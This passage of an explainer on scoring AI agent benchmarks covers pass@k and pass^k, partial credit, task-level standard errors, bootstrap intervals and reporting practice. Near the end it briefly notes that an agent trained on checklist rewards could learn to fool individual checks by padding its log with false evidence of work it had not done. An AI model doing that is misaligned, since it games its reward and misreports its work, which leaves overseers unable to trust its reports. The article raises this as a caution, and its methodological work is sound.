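Real agents show large gaps too. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues succeeded in 34.4% of single runs, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 operations research tasks three times. It completed 47 at least once but only 14 every time.

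Ye and colleagues run each task three times and count a run as passed if it scores more than 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed 82.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@3), but Sonnet passed 67.8% all three times (pass^3) and Gemini 57.8%. Sonnet had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, by about five of 199 tasks. When the researchers made tool calls fail at random, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points.

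Pass@k is relevant to a user only if something, such as a set of tests, can identify a successful run. If the user receives one result and can't check it, the chance of success is the single-run success rate.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to partial credit. Its MaxProgressRate@k takes the highest share of subgoals an agent met in any of k runs of a task, then averages this over tasks. With 20 runs, this score can hide large differences between agents. On a set of easy airline-booking tasks with a simulated expert user, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large both scored 100%, although their average progress was 95% and 65%. One could also take the lowest share in k runs, which would be the partial-credit version of pass^k.

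### How uncertain each rate is

A benchmark with 100 tasks and ten subgoals per task produces 1,000 verdicts, but they aren't independent. An agent that opens the wrong file may miss eight subgoals in the same task. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, should therefore be calculated with each task as one observation.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once. It completes 40, meets seven of ten subgoals in each of another 30, and meets three of ten in each of the last 30. Its task success rate is 40% and its subgoal success rate is 70%.

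| Rate | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) | 4.9 points |
| Subgoal success, from the 100 task scores | √(0.084 / 100) | 2.9 points |
| Subgoal success, treating all subgoals as independent | √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) | 1.4 points |

The 0.084 is the variance of the 100 task scores. The calculation in the last row is wrong because it treats subgoals of the same task as independent, which makes the result look twice as precise as it is. In this example, the 1,000 verdicts carry as much information as 250 independent ones.

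The subgoal success rate has the smaller standard error here, but it isn't always better at detecting improvement. Suppose a new version of the agent completes 50% of the tasks and its failed runs still meet half of their subgoals on average. Task success rises by 10 points, about 2.0 standard errors, while subgoal success rises by 5 points, about 1.7 standard errors. If the new version instead gets further only in runs that still fail, only the subgoal success rate can detect the improvement.

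When agents attempt each task several times, a common way to calculate an interval is to resample whole tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Average the results of all runs at each task, which gives one number per task.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the numbers for the drawn tasks.
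4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The same procedure works for either rate. Treating every run as independent would again make the interval too narrow. With 15 tasks and five runs each, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) puts the difference in width at a factor of about 1.5. For the same reason, *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) resamples 72 tasks rather than the 284 observations within them.

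Tasks can also resemble each other. The 84 main tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026) use only 11 game scenes, so the researchers recalculated the standard errors with whole scenes as the unit. The standard errors grew by 6% on average, so the overlap had little effect there. It could matter more in a benchmark such as ClawForge, which generates 362 tasks from 17 scenarios.

To compare two agents on the same tasks, one should resample the task-by-task differences in their results. Suppose a second agent completes 50 of the 100 tasks, including 12 that the first agent failed, and fails two that the first completed. The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of 3.6 points if the calculation pairs the results by task and 7.0 if it treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Only the paired calculation gives clear evidence of a difference.

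An interval for one evaluation may still miss changes from one day to the next. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, reran an unchanged system on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The average success rate was the same, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

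### Matching the rule to the purpose

For an agent that will work without supervision, the task success rate should come first because, as Shepard and Salimans argue in AutomationBench, businesses don't want half-finished workflows. If the agent will do the same job every day, pass^k is a better guide than a single-run rate. Actions that could cause serious harm need gates, or at least a separate count of violations.

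If a person will finish the work, a weighted fraction is more useful, with each subgoal weighted by how long it would take that person. Suppose a job normally takes an hour, and the agent completes parts that would have taken 40 minutes. The weighted score is 67%, but if the person then needs 15 minutes to find out what is missing, the agent has saved only 25 minutes, so the score overstates the benefit. If the person can't tell what is missing, strict success is again the better measure.

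No single score is enough to explain why an agent fails. The results of each check show whether the agent usually misses the same subgoal or different ones, which readers can't tell from a score based on half credit or a threshold.

In training, extra credit for finishing can keep partial rewards from favoring a strategy that never finishes. In the earlier example of two strategies, the one that never finishes has the higher average under a plain fraction, 0.80 against 0.72. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the one that finishes 60% of the time has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.40. But the rule doesn't stop an agent from learning to fool individual checks. Qin and colleagues recommend against using their checklists as a training reward without further study, because an agent could learn to fill its log with convincing evidence of work it hadn't done.

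### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to tell what the agent finished, how far it got otherwise, and how much the result depends on the scoring choices. That requires:

- **Both rates**, from the same runs, with intervals based on tasks. The two rates ranked agents almost identically in MESSIER, but one can't assume this for other benchmarks. A threshold or combined score can appear as well, with its formula.
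- **The list of subgoals and their weights.** It should mark which are critical, which are milestones, and which an idle agent would meet.
- **The results of each check**, ideally for every run, so that others can apply a different rule. The report should also name any judge model and say how often it abstained. In Bank-World, a change of judge altered which model led on mean reward. In MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second under one judge and fifth under another.
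- **The number of tasks and the number of runs per task**, and whether the score is an average, the best of k or success in all k.
- **The moment of scoring.** Chong and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo a completed milestone, so a booking that it makes and later cancels could still earn credit. A check of the final state would give none.

A short report on the invented agent above could read: "The agent completed 40% of 100 tasks (95% interval 30% to 50%) and met 70% of subgoals on average (64% to 76%). Each task had ten equally weighted subgoals. The agent attempted each task once, and programs checked the final state."
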